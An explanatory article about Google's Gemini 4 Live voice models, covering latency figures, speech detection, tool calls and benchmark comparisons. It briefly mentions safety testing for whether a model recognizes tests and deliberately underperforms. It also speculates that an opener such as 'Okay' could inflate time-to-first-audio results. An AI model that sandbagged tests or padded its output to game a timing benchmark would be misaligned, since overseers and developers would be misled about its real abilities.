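# Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate: Google's real-time voice models of December 2026

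## What Google released and how real-time voice models work

Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate are AI speech models that Google released on 2 December 2026. Gemini 4 Live holds spoken conversations and can take in pictures from a camera or screen during them. Gemini 4 Live Translate turns speech in one language into speech in another while the speaker is still talking. Both belong to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and Google groups them under the name Gemini 4 Audio, according to *Gemini 4 Live*, the model's entry in the software directory TrustList.

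Google's main claim for both models is speed. In *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, McNeal (2026) reported for the technology site Android Authority that Google puts Gemini 4 Live's time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, less than a third of its predecessor's. Time to first audio is the time from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the model's reply. Google also reports that the model scored 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0, a benchmark of simulated customer-service calls in which the model must use tools. For Gemini 4 Live Translate, Google says the wait from the start of the original speech to the first translated sound has dropped from over three seconds to under two. In the launch post, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, Li and Crew (2026) also promised more than 2,000 preset voices and a proactive video mode, in which the model watches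 a camera or screen and speaks without being asked when something relevant changes. Developers can also have the model speak in a particular person's voice, a feature called voice replication.

Google says both models are on a Pareto frontier, Gemini 4 Live for speed and reasoning and Gemini 4 Live Translate for speed and translation quality. A model is on the frontier if any competitor that beats it on one measure does worse on the other. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because a model can qualify just by being the fastest in the comparison, even if it reasons badly, or by reasoning best, even if it is the slowest.

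### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Developers use the Gemini Live API to stream audio and video to the Live models and receive speech back. In a Live session, the application opens one connection that carries sound in both directions, like a phone call, and the server keeps track of the conversation so far. With an ordinary text model, the application instead sends a complete question and then receives the answer.

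Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* gives the technical details for the generation just before Gemini 4 Live. The application sends microphone audio at 16,000 samples per second with 16 bits per sample, or 32 kilobytes per second. It sends video as one still image per second, so the model can miss a gesture that lasts half a second. Speech comes back at 24,000 samples per second. The application sends the audio in small pieces as the person talks, so the server can start processing a sentence before the person finishes it.

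The server then uses voice activity detection, which detects when a person starts or stops speaking, to decide when to answer. A simple detector labels each short slice of sound as speech or silence and ends the turn after a set amount of silence. If the detector waits only a quarter of a second, it will cut off a caller who pauses to find an order number. If it waits a full second, every reply starts at least a second late, however fast the model is. More elaborate detectors also use the words and intonation, since a caller who pauses after "my number is" hasn't finished the sentence.

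Gemini Live runs this detection on Google's servers by default, but developers can replace it. Users of LiveKit, a platform for real-time audio and video, discuss how in the forum thread *Livekit realtime using gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio*. Developers have to switch off Google's automatic detection and supply a separate speech-to-text model, because LiveKit's detector needs a transcript. Using LiveKit's detector instead gives developers more control over the timing but adds another system to run and pay for.

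A pause doesn't always mean that the speaker wants the model to reply. Two people may be talking to each other near a phone that is listening. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes an optional setting, proactive audio, that makes the model respond only to speech directed at the device.

Once the turn is over, the model generates its reply piece by piece, and the server sends each piece of sound as soon as it is ready. The application can therefore start playing the reply before the model has finished generating it. The model has to generate sound faster than the application plays it, or the listener will hear gaps, so unplayed sound usually builds up in the application.

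When a question needs information that the model does not have, the model makes a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to look up an order. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes two ways of handling the wait for the result. Some Live models do not start responding until the result arrives, so the caller hears nothing in the meantime. Other models can make the call in the background and keep talking. Some of these also let the developer choose whether the model should absorb the result silently, wait for a pause to mention it, or interrupt itself to report it.

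People also interrupt the model, which engineers call barge-in, so detection has to keep running while the model speaks. When it picks up a new voice, the server stops generating, and the application has to discard the audio it has received but not yet played. Otherwise the old answer would keep playing for several seconds. The record of the conversation also needs correcting, because if it includes the whole answer, the model may later refer to something the person never heard.

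A cough, a television or the model's own voice coming back through the loudspeaker can be mistaken for an interruption and stop a reply that the user wanted to hear. A real interruption can also go undetected or only partly stop the reply. In the LiveKit thread, a developer whose next reply timed out after an interruption was told that the earlier reply had probably not fully stopped. Google Cloud listed more reliable interruption in loud places among the improvements in its 2.5 generation.

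### Cascades and native audio models

The older design for a voice assistant is a cascade, in which one system transcribes speech, a text model writes an answer, and a third system reads it aloud. Each system has to produce something before the next can begin, so the delays add up. Suppose the transcriber takes 0.2 seconds after the last word to finish its text, the text model takes 0.4 seconds to write an opening phrase, and the synthetic voice takes 0.2 seconds to start reading it. The caller waits 0.8 seconds, plus the silence that the detector required. Network delays add to the wait if the three systems run in different data centres.

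Engineers can hide part of this delay. The transcriber can work while the person is still talking, and the speech synthesizer can start on the first phrase while the text model writes the rest. The synthesizer needs more than a single word to start, though, because the right intonation depends on what follows.

A cascade also discards information, such as tone of voice, at the first step. The word "fine" looks the same in a transcript whether the speaker was pleased or furious. Errors carry forward too. If the transcriber turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the text model has no audio to check.

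A native audio model is a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, with no separate transcription or speech-synthesis steps. It can respond to tone and hesitation as well as words. Google has also used an intermediate design called a "half cascade", which takes in sound directly but writes its answer as text, and a separate speech-synthesis step turns that text into sound. A 2025 edition of the capabilities guide divided Google's Live models into "native audio" and "half cascade".

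Cascades still have the practical advantage that a company can replace one component without touching the others and check the text of an answer before the caller hears it. Native audio models offer only part of this. Google's API can supply transcripts of both sides of a conversation, but they run alongside the audio, so a mistake in the transcript does not prove that the model misinterpreted the audio. Developers who want a text chat can open an audio session and display the transcript of what the model says, a workaround described in a guide to one Gemini software library on HexDocs, a documentation site for programmers.

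Even without the hand-offs, the system must still detect when the person has finished, and tool calls and reasoning still take time. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* gives figures for how much delay reasoning can add. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests and ranks AI models, ran an earlier Google voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. It tested the model at different thinking levels, which developers set to control how much the model reasons before it answers. The model scored 95.9% and took 2.98 seconds to respond at the highest level, compared with 70.5% and 0.96 seconds at the lowest.

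Accuracy therefore rose by about 25 percentage points when the model took two seconds longer to respond. The questions are puzzles, and the lowest setting would probably reduce accuracy much less on a simple request, such as asking for a shop's opening hours. Even so, a response time means little without the thinking level that produced it and the model's accuracy at that level.

### Google's earlier Live models

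Gemini 4 Live is the latest in a series that Google has revised several times in little over a year. Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which offered 30 voices in 24 languages, was in public preview by autumn 2025; an earlier edition of Google Cloud's API overview lists a version with September 2025 in its name. Google released an improved version on 12 December 2025. On the same day, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced a related test of live translation through headphones.

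The December update was mostly about making the model dependable enough for business calls. Xu and Sainath, in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, reported that it followed developers' instructions 90% of the time, up from 84%, and made better use of what the user had said earlier in a conversation. It scored 71.5% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, a test of multi-step tool calls with constraints. Google presented this as the leading result, though the model still failed more than a quarter of the test. Among the customers quoted in the post, United Wholesale Mortgage, an American lender, credited its assistant, together with Google's model, with generating more than 14,000 loans, but there is no figure for how many of those it would have made anyway.

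Gemini 3.1 Flash Live followed on 26 March 2026. According to Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, the model was better at separating speech from traffic or television noise, followed its instructions more closely when a conversation took an unexpected turn, and responded faster. Google also said that it recognized pitch and pace better than the 2.5 model. The post puts the number of supported languages at more than 90, while Google Cloud's later overview of the API lists 24. The two counts probably use different standards of support, so developers may want to test the languages they need.

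On 15 September 2026 Google split its Live line into two models. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented them as the company's most advanced models for live dialogue. According to *Live dialogue*, a product page from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Live was the economical choice for companies with large numbers of calls. The Extended Thinking version was for difficult problems with several steps, and it told the user about its progress as it worked. These updates fill what would otherwise be a long silence and show the user that the call is still connected, though they don't make the answer arrive any sooner. Google DeepMind also advertised accurate handling of phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses, which a single wrong character can make useless.

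Google also put the Extended Thinking model into its consumer products, including Gmail and the note-taking app Keep, as Li (2026) reported in the 9to5Google article *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*. Gemini 4 Live arrived 78 days later, so developers who had just moved to the September models soon faced another change.

Google developed translation separately. On 26 August 2025, it announced live translation features for the Translate app (Sheets, 2025, *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*). By November it had an experimental model specifically for speech-to-speech translation, which it offered only privately. It began the headphone test in December, first on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India.

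The headphone version had two modes. In continuous listening, the app translated nearby speech from any supported language into the wearer's own. In two-way conversation, an English speaker talking with a Hindi speaker heard English in the headphones, and the phone played the Hindi translation aloud after the English speaker finished. Google said the system kept the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, and that it covered more than 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs. Some combinations were apparently missing, since 70 languages make 2,415 possible pairs.

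Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, the direct predecessor of Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 9 June 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that it reached developers, business users of Google Meet and users of the public Translate app at the same time. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasts it with turn-by-turn systems, which wait for the speaker to finish before translating.

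Translating without that wait is hard because languages put their words in different orders. The German sentence "Ich habe den Brief gestern nicht geschrieben" means "I did not write the letter yesterday", but the "not" and the verb come at the end. A system that starts speaking English after "Ich habe den Brief" has to guess whether the speaker wrote, lost or burned the letter. If it waits for more words, its translation will be more accurate but later. Every system for continuous translation, like a human interpreter, has to balance accuracy against delay.

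### Rival voice models

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, describes the launch as a challenge to OpenAI and ElevenLabs in particular. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has GPT-Live-1 for spoken conversation and Realtime models for developers building their own voice applications. ElevenLabs first became known for synthetic voices, the last stage of a cascade, and also sells complete voice agents. Another competitor, xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has its own voice agent.

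Step-Audio is a family of speech models from the Chinese company StepFun. Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime scored 97.0% on Big Bench Audio in a comparison The Decoder reported in March 2026, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its highest thinking level. Google has since replaced that Gemini model twice.

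## How Gemini 4 Live works, according to Google's technical documents

On launch day, Google DeepMind published a model card for Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate. A model card is a developer's short description of a model's design, test results and known weaknesses. TrustList reports that, according to the card, Gemini 4 Live accepts audio, images, video and text, and replies in audio and text. It can work with up to 128,000 tokens at once (its context window) and produce up to 64,000. Tokens are the small units into which a model divides text, sound and pictures.

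Google's previous Live models reply only in sound, according to its Live API guide, so the text output is probably a transcript of the speech. Gemini 4 Live Translate accepts only audio, but has the same outputs and token limits as Gemini 4 Live, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* shows that the previous translation model could not make tool calls or reason before it spoke. An interpreter needs these abilities less, because it translates requests rather than carrying them out.

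Gemini 4 Live's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, 23 months before its release. Its training data therefore doesn't cover later events, including the releases of all the earlier Live models described above. For anything recent, it needs a search tool or information from the developer. Google Cloud lists Google Search among the tools available through the Gemini Live API. A developer building an assistant for a shop would still have to connect it to the shop's records, since a web search won't reliably find today's stock.

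### A Gemini 4 model built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro

According to TrustList, the card describes Gemini 4 Live as built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, with extra abilities from a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose model that Google introduced in November 2025. The "4" in the name therefore reflects when Google released Gemini 4 Live, although most of the underlying model is a generation older. The early knowledge cutoff is consistent with this account.

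Gemini 3 Pro accepted audio but produced only text, and it did not work with the Live API, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*. Google must therefore have added the ability to generate speech, either through further training or with an extra component. Gemini 3 Pro also accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens of input, about eight times as many as Gemini 4 Live. Google may have chosen the smaller limit for speed, since a model generally needs more computation for each new token as the conversation grows. Gemini 4 Live's limits of 128,000 and 64,000 tokens are the same as those Google DeepMind gives for both of the earlier Gemini 3.8 Live models.

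Much less is public about Hydrogen. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's index *Model cards* included a card for Argon, another Gemini 4 model, but none for Hydrogen. TrustList does not specify which abilities came from Hydrogen or how Google transferred them. Google may have used distillation, a common method in which developers train one model on another's answers. This would have let Google pass on some of Hydrogen's skills while keeping Gemini 3 Pro as the base.

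Google has previously given voice models higher version numbers than their base models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) described that year's translation and transcription models as additions to the Gemini 3 series. Test results for Argon or any other Gemini 4 model are therefore a poor guide to Gemini 4 Live, and developers need results for the voice model itself.

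### Thinking levels

Most of the available detail on how the Live models behave comes from Google's Live API guide. Google wrote this edition before the launch, so it covers Gemini 3.8 Live, the model that Gemini 4 Live replaces, and two others. Interruptions, speech detection and session limits are described there for the API as a whole, and they probably still apply. Thinking and tool calls are less certain, because they already differed among the three older models:

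| Model | Thinking | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal, low, medium or high; minimal by default | The model waits for the result |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Built in, with no adjustable level | In the background by default; waiting is optional |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Low, medium or high | Always in the background |

When a model thinks, it generates intermediate reasoning that the caller does not hear. Gemini 3.8 Live can alternate between thinking and speaking within a reply. The Extended Thinking version reasons in the background while the conversation continues.

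Developers can request summaries of the Extended Thinking model's reasoning. If an assistant changes the wrong booking, a summary may help the developer find out whether the assistant misheard the date or chose the wrong entry from a list. However, the summaries leave out most of the reasoning.

The differences among the models also make upgrades harder. A developer moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to Gemini 3.8 Live has to delete the thinking level setting because the newer model does not support it. Anyone moving to Gemini 4 Live should check this setting again.

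### Changing a booking by voice

Suppose a restaurant has built a telephone assistant on Gemini 3.8 Live, and a caller asks to move a Friday booking from seven o'clock to eight. When the session began, the restaurant's application gave the model a list of tools, including one that changes a booking and requires a name, a date and a new time.

The application streams the caller's voice to Google's server, which detects when the caller has finished speaking. The model then sends the application a call to the booking tool with the name, date and new time. The application, not Google's server, has to pass the request to the restaurant's booking system and send the result back.

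If the call runs in the background, the model can keep talking. It might say, "Let me see if eight o'clock is free." Saying "I've moved your table to eight" at this point would be false if the restaurant turned out to be full, so developers can instruct the model not to announce success until it has the result.

Gemini 3.8 Live is one of the models that let the developer choose whether the model waits for a pause to report the result, interrupts to report it, or takes it in silently. A confirmed booking can usually wait for a pause. News that the restaurant is full on Friday may be worth an interruption if the caller has moved on to asking about parking. Silence suits information that the model may need later, such as a note that the caller is a regular customer.

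The Extended Thinking version does not offer this choice. The server normally sends a signal when the model has completed its turn, but this version may still be reasoning in the background at that point. An application that hung up as soon as it received the signal could cut the caller off before the model had confirmed the booking. A separate status shows whether the session is in progress or idle.

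A developer can avoid most of these problems by making Gemini 3.8 Live wait for each result before it speaks. The silence hardly matters if the booking system responds in a fifth of a second, but after five seconds the caller may think the call has dropped.

### What happens when the caller interrupts

Suppose the caller says "Actually, make it nine" while the model is still talking about eight o'clock. According to Google's guide, the server cancels the reply, discards any part it has not yet sent, drops pending tool calls, and gives the application a list of the dropped calls.

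Cancelling a tool call does not reverse anything the call has already done. The restaurant's booking system may have moved the table to eight just before the caller spoke. The model would not have received the result, so it could still treat the booking as set for seven. A careful developer would have the application check the booking after each cancelled call and, if necessary, undo the change.

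Conversely, the server may drop a booking request that the caller still wants if it treats a cough or an "mm-hm" as an interruption while the model is speaking. Background tool calls make this more likely, since the model is often talking while the request is pending. The application can detect the dropped request from the list of cancelled calls and try again.

When the caller interrupts, the server corrects its history of the conversation by keeping only the part of the reply that it has already sent. This may not match what the caller heard, because the server usually sends sound faster than the application plays it. If three seconds of speech were still waiting to be played when the caller interrupted, the history would include three seconds that the caller never heard. That could matter if those seconds contained the price or the new time.

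Typed messages can also interrupt the model. The API has one channel for live input, which favours speed over strict order, and another for adding messages to the conversation in a fixed sequence. A message on the second channel always stops the model if the application marks it as a completed turn, so an application that sends routine updates this way could repeatedly interrupt the model.

### Adjusting speech detection

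Developers can change four settings in the server's voice activity detection. Two control its sensitivity to the start and end of speech. Lowering the start sensitivity should reduce false interruptions from coughs and background noise, but it may also cause the server to miss a quiet caller.

A third setting, prefix padding, controls how much audio the model receives from just before the detected start of speech. The detector needs a moment to recognize a voice, so without padding it may cut off part of the first syllable, such as the "s" in "sixteen."

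The fourth setting is the length of silence that ends a turn, and it affects every reply. Google says the default is about 800 milliseconds and recommends between 500 and 800. At 100 or 200 milliseconds, the server may split one sentence into fragments, which worsens the transcripts and replies. The sample code in the same guide uses 100 milliseconds, so developers who copy it unchanged will get a value Google advises against.

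The default 800-millisecond wait for silence is also longer than the 0.39 seconds that Google reports as Gemini 4 Live's time to first audio, so that figure cannot include the wait.

Developers can shorten the wait by having the application detect the end of speech. In this setup, which Google calls hybrid detection, the server detects when the user starts speaking, and the application sends a signal when the user stops. The server then responds without waiting for its usual period of silence. If the application misses the end, the server's detector takes over. Hybrid detection works well with a button that the user holds down while talking, since releasing it clearly marks the end of the turn.

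Developers can also turn off the server's detector and have the application mark the start and end of speech. The server then no longer adds the sound from before the detected start, and it reacts as soon as the application marks the end. Google recommends that the application wait for at least 500 milliseconds of silence before marking the end. If developers follow that advice, removing the server's delay saves at most about 0.3 seconds.

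### How long a conversation can last

Audio takes up a fixed number of tokens per second, but Google's Live API guide does not give the number. Dividing the 128,000-token context by that number gives the maximum seconds of audio it can hold. The context would hold about 67 minutes of audio at 32 tokens per second, or about 21 minutes at 100. The real total would be lower because instructions, tool descriptions and tool results also take up space.

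Most audio calls would reach Google's time limit before filling the context window. Google limits audio-only sessions to 15 minutes unless the developer extends them, and audio would have to use about 142 tokens per second to fill the context in that time. Sessions with video are limited to two minutes. Each image also uses tokens, but developers can reduce the number by choosing a lower resolution. The server regularly reports how many tokens a session has used.

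According to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the connection between the application and the server has its own time limit of about 10 minutes. The server sends a warning about 60 seconds before it closes the connection. The application can then open a new connection and resume the same session, so the caller doesn't have to repeat anything. It can also do this after a brief network failure.

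To go beyond the 15 minutes, the developer can turn on context compression, which makes the server keep the conversation within the token limit. Google says that sessions can then continue indefinitely, but the context does not grow, so some of the conversation has to be removed or shortened. A booking number from the first minute might no longer be available in the fortieth. Storing such details in the application and supplying them again when the model needs them is safer. For restoring a long conversation, Google advises developers to send one summary instead of every earlier turn.

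### Safety information and missing details

TrustList's summary of the Gemini 4 Audio card covers the model's capabilities and availability but includes no safety results. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gives some idea of how Google has handled safety in this series. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its internal safety and responsibility teams ran evaluations and red teaming on that model. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and acceptable uses.

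Gemini 3 Pro's card is a weak substitute for a list of voice-specific limitations. That model writes its answers, so its card is unlikely to cover problems such as talking over a caller or delivering bad news in a cheerful voice. The Live API has an optional setting, affective dialog, that makes the model adjust its style to the speaker's tone. With this setting on, a model that mistakes a nervous laugh for amusement may give the right information in an unsuitable manner, which tests of written answers would not reveal.

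Google has published a much fuller safety document for a different Gemini 4 model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks, and includes testing by outside organizations. It also covers whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately performs badly on them. Argon's results may not apply to Gemini 4 Live, which mainly builds on Gemini 3 Pro.

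By default, Google expects a company's server to connect to the Live API on behalf of its customers. A phone app can connect directly, which may reduce delay, but Google warns in its developer documentation that the app should use short-lived credentials. Someone could extract a permanent key from the app and run sessions at the company's expense.

Neither Google's Live API guide nor Google Cloud's overview describes the architecture of the Live models in any detail. They do not give the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), explain how the models turn sound into tokens, or identify the recordings Google used for training. The choice of recordings matters to anyone whose customers speak with a regional accent, because a model usually understands speech best when it resembles the training data. The guide lists 99 supported languages but gives no error rates for them.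 Developers cannot directly set the language of a native audio model, which selects one based on the audio it receives. A developer whose callers mix two languages therefore needs to test whether the model selects the right language, as well as whether its answers are good.

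## Timing tests: what the 0.39-second figure measures

The 0.39-second figure Google reports for Gemini 4 Live is the average time the model took to start speaking after hearing a spoken puzzle. Artificial Analysis ran the test, apparently with the model at its high thinking level. It also found that 95% of the model's responses began with a short opener, such as "Let me...", before the answer. Callers therefore usually wait longer than 0.39 seconds for the information they asked for.

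### How Artificial Analysis times a reply

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines time to first audio as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate its first token of audio on the Big Bench Audio questions. There are 1,000 questions, 250 for each of four tasks: judging whether an argument is logically valid, working out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, counting certain items in a list of possessions, and deciding whether someone is telling the truth when several people accuse one another of lying.

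The recorded questions are also easier to hear than most callers' speech. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* explains that Artificial Analysis generated the recordings with 23 synthetic voices, compared each one with a transcript and reviewed the difficult cases by hand. Real callers hesitate, correct themselves and talk over traffic. The test measures how fast the model responds to a clear, complete question, so it gives little indication of how the model would respond to a caller who stops halfway through an order number.

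Artificial Analysis does not specify when it starts timing. LLM Reference's *TTFA*, an entry in a directory of AI benchmarks, says the measurement starts at the end of the user's speech. Since 0.39 seconds is too short to include the server's default wait for silence, the test software may signal the end of the question to the server, or timing may start only after the server has detected the end. In an ordinary call that relies on the server's detector, the wait for silence is added to the 0.39 seconds.

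LLM Reference also describes the results as medians, whereas Artificial Analysis calls them averages. If, for example, 95 of 100 replies started after 0.25 seconds and the other five after 3 seconds, the average would be 0.39 seconds but the median would be 0.25. The five slow replies would annoy callers much more than the average suggests.

Artificial Analysis also does not describe where its test computer was or how it reached Google's servers. A connection from a nearby data centre would add very little delay, but a telephone call would add more. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* lists some of the causes, including conversion between audio formats and the buffers that smooth out sound arriving unevenly. Twilio, which sells telephone and messaging services to developers, calls the network one of the most variable parts of the total delay. LiveKit measures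 the network's round trip separately in its own tests of models, so that distance does not make a model look slow. Artificial Analysis gives no similar breakdown of the 0.39 seconds, so developers have to measure the delay on their own callers' connections.

### Who measured the 0.39 seconds

Reports of the launch disagree about who measured the 0.39-second figure. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026) attributes it to Google's own tests. *0.39秒就能开口！谷歌发布Gemini 4系列两款音频模型 响应速度超OpenAI* (Sina, 2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to Artificial Analysis data that Google published.

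The other times in Google's comparison support Sina's account. Sina gives 1.18 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Live and 1.21, 1.24 and 1.34 seconds for three OpenAI models. All four match Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* to the hundredth of a second, which would be unlikely if Google had run its own test. Google has also used the company's results before, stating in its evaluation notes for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live that Artificial Analysis had run Big Bench Audio.

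Google's 0.39 seconds and Artificial Analysis's identical average are therefore almost certainly the same measurement, so their agreement doesn't make the number more likely to be right. The measurement is still better evidence than Google's own test would be, because Artificial Analysis times competing models on the same questions.

### Earlier Google models and rivals

The leaderboard had these results shortly before Gemini 4 Live came out. The last column is the share of Big Bench Audio questions each model answered correctly.

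| Model and setting | Time to first audio (seconds) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | 0.63 | 68.6% |
| The same model with thinking | 3.87 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.96 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 2.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 1.35 | 97.7% |
| Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 | 57.5% |
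| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 | 85.0% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max (ElevenLabs) | 0.57 | 98.8% |
| Phonic 1, high | 0.61 | 98.9% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 (xAI) | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (OpenAI), minimal | 0.97 | 86.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (OpenAI), high | 1.21 | 95.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (OpenAI), Sol, low | 1.24 | 89.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 (OpenAI), Astra, medium | 1.34 | 90.1% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime (StepFun) | 8.83 | 99.7% |

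The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live differ slightly from those The Decoder reported in March. Artificial Analysis has since changed its grading to recognize correct answers in long-winded replies, which may explain the higher scores.

Google's claim that Gemini 4 Live is more than three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live is only just correct, since 1.18 divided by 0.39 is 3.03. Gemini 4 Live started speaking nearly eight times as fast as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high thinking, about two and a half times as fast as that model at minimal thinking, and only 1.6 times as fast as the 2.5 model without thinking, which Google offered more than a year earlier. Google's Live models had become slower to start speaking, and much better at the puzzles, before Gemini 4 Live reversed the trend in speed.

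Gemini 4 Live is clearly faster than OpenAI's models. For GPT-Realtime-2.1, Google used the 1.21 seconds from that model's high setting, which is reasonable if Gemini 4 Live was also set to high. At its minimal setting, GPT-Realtime-2.1 takes 0.97 seconds, still more than twice as long as Gemini 4 Live.

The lead over ElevenLabs is much smaller. Eleven Realtime v1 Max starts speaking 0.18 seconds later than Gemini 4 Live, and it answers nearly all the puzzles correctly. Callers may not notice the extra wait, especially on a connection whose delay varies by more than 0.18 seconds.

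Raon SpeechChat was already faster than Gemini 4 Live, at 0.04 seconds, though it got more than two-fifths of the puzzles wrong. Listeners may not hear speech that quickly, however. Artificial Analysis times the first token of audio, which does not have to contain a word, and some voice models generate sound continuously, including silence while they listen.

### The thinking level behind the figure

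Sina reports that the 0.39-second time comes from the high thinking level. Other launch coverage, including McNeal's article and TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), gives the time without specifying a thinking level. In a launch-day post that TestingCatalog reproduces, Google CEO Sundar Pichai mentioned high thinking only in connection with the 79.6% task score. If Sina is right, the fastest time and the best task score come from the same setting.

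This would have been surprising in March, when high thinking made Gemini 3.1 Flash Live two seconds slower to start. The added delay is much smaller in more recent models. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, set to high, took only 0.17 seconds longer to start than Gemini 3.8 Live.

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 changed in a similar way within a few months. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 2.33 seconds at the high setting. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the same time and 1.12 seconds at the minimal setting. On the later leaderboard, the high setting takes 1.14 seconds and the minimal setting is still at 1.12. Faster servers would probably have shortened both times, so the change seems specific to the high setting.

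A likely explanation for all of these results is that newer models start speaking before they finish reasoning, as Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking does. The thinking level of such a model can greatly affect when the answer arrives while barely affecting when the first sound does.

The 0.39 seconds and the 79.6% come from different tests, even if they share a setting. Artificial Analysis measured the time on single questions that required no tools, while the task score comes from simulated calls that required them. A customer in one of those calls could hear a reply begin after 0.39 seconds and then wait several more seconds for a database lookup, so the two results together do not show that Gemini 4 Live completes tasks quickly.

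### When the answer itself begins

Because 95% of the answers began with an opener, the 0.39 seconds mostly measures how quickly the model starts a phrase like "Let me...". The time to reach the answer itself depends on the length of the opener and any pause after it.

Suppose a caller asks Gemini 4 Live how many items on an order are out of stock, and the model replies, "Let me count those. Three of them are." The example below assumes that the server waits for 800 milliseconds of silence, the default in Google's guide to its earlier Live models, and that the 0.39 seconds starts after that wait. It also assumes that the model speaks about three words per second, so the four-word opener lasts about 1.3 seconds. The answer is assumed to follow without a pause, with no network delay.

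| Step | Length (seconds) | Time since the caller's last word (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The server waits for silence (assumed) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model starts to speak (average in the test) | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| The model finishes its opener (assumed) | 1.30 | 2.49 |

The caller hears the first sound after about 1.2 seconds and the word "three" after about 2.5. A push-to-talk button can remove the wait for silence, which would reduce these times to about 0.4 and 1.7 seconds. If the model had to check a stock database first, the answer could come much later.

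Now suppose that Gemini 3.8 Live answered the same question with no opener. After the same wait for silence, it would take its average of 1.18 seconds to start speaking, so the caller would hear the answer after 1.98 seconds, half a second sooner than with Gemini 4 Live. Gemini 3.8 Live would reach the answer first whenever Gemini 4 Live's opener lasted longer than 0.79 seconds, the difference between their times to first audio. Gemini 3.8 Live may also use openers, but this hypothetical example shows that a model can be three times as fast to first audio and still be slower to give the answer.

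Other measures only partly solve the problem. LiveKit records the time a model takes to produce its first complete sentence, according to its *Benchmarks*, and this can be much longer than the time to the first token if the model begins with a short fragment. The timer would run past an opener like "Well," but would stop at "Let me count those," which is a complete sentence. A better test would record when the model speaks the first word of the actual answer. Testers could find that moment from a transcript with a time for each word, but they would need a consistent rule for where the opener ends.

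The 95% may also be higher than callers would hear in everyday use. People say "let me see" more often before solving a puzzle than before giving their own name, and a model trained on human speech might do the same. Testing it with simple questions, such as whether a shop opens on Sundays, would show whether it also uses openers when the answer is easy.

### Does the opener hide a delay or hold the floor?

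The opener may hide a delay. The clock stops at the first sound of any kind, so a developer could improve a model's result by training it to start every reply with "Okay", even if the reasoning took just as long as before. If so, the drop from 1.18 to 0.39 seconds may come as much from a change in what the model says first as from faster computation. No public evidence shows how much each contributed.

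The other reading is that the model is holding the floor, as people do when they signal that it is their turn to speak and that an answer is coming. Its behaviour during longer tasks fits this reading. TestingCatalog reports that when a request needs several tool calls, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges it right away and keeps talking while the work continues.

Research on conversation explains why people need such phrases. In *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield, Brown and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in recordings of informal talk in ten languages. The average gap was about 0.2 seconds, and language averages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish.

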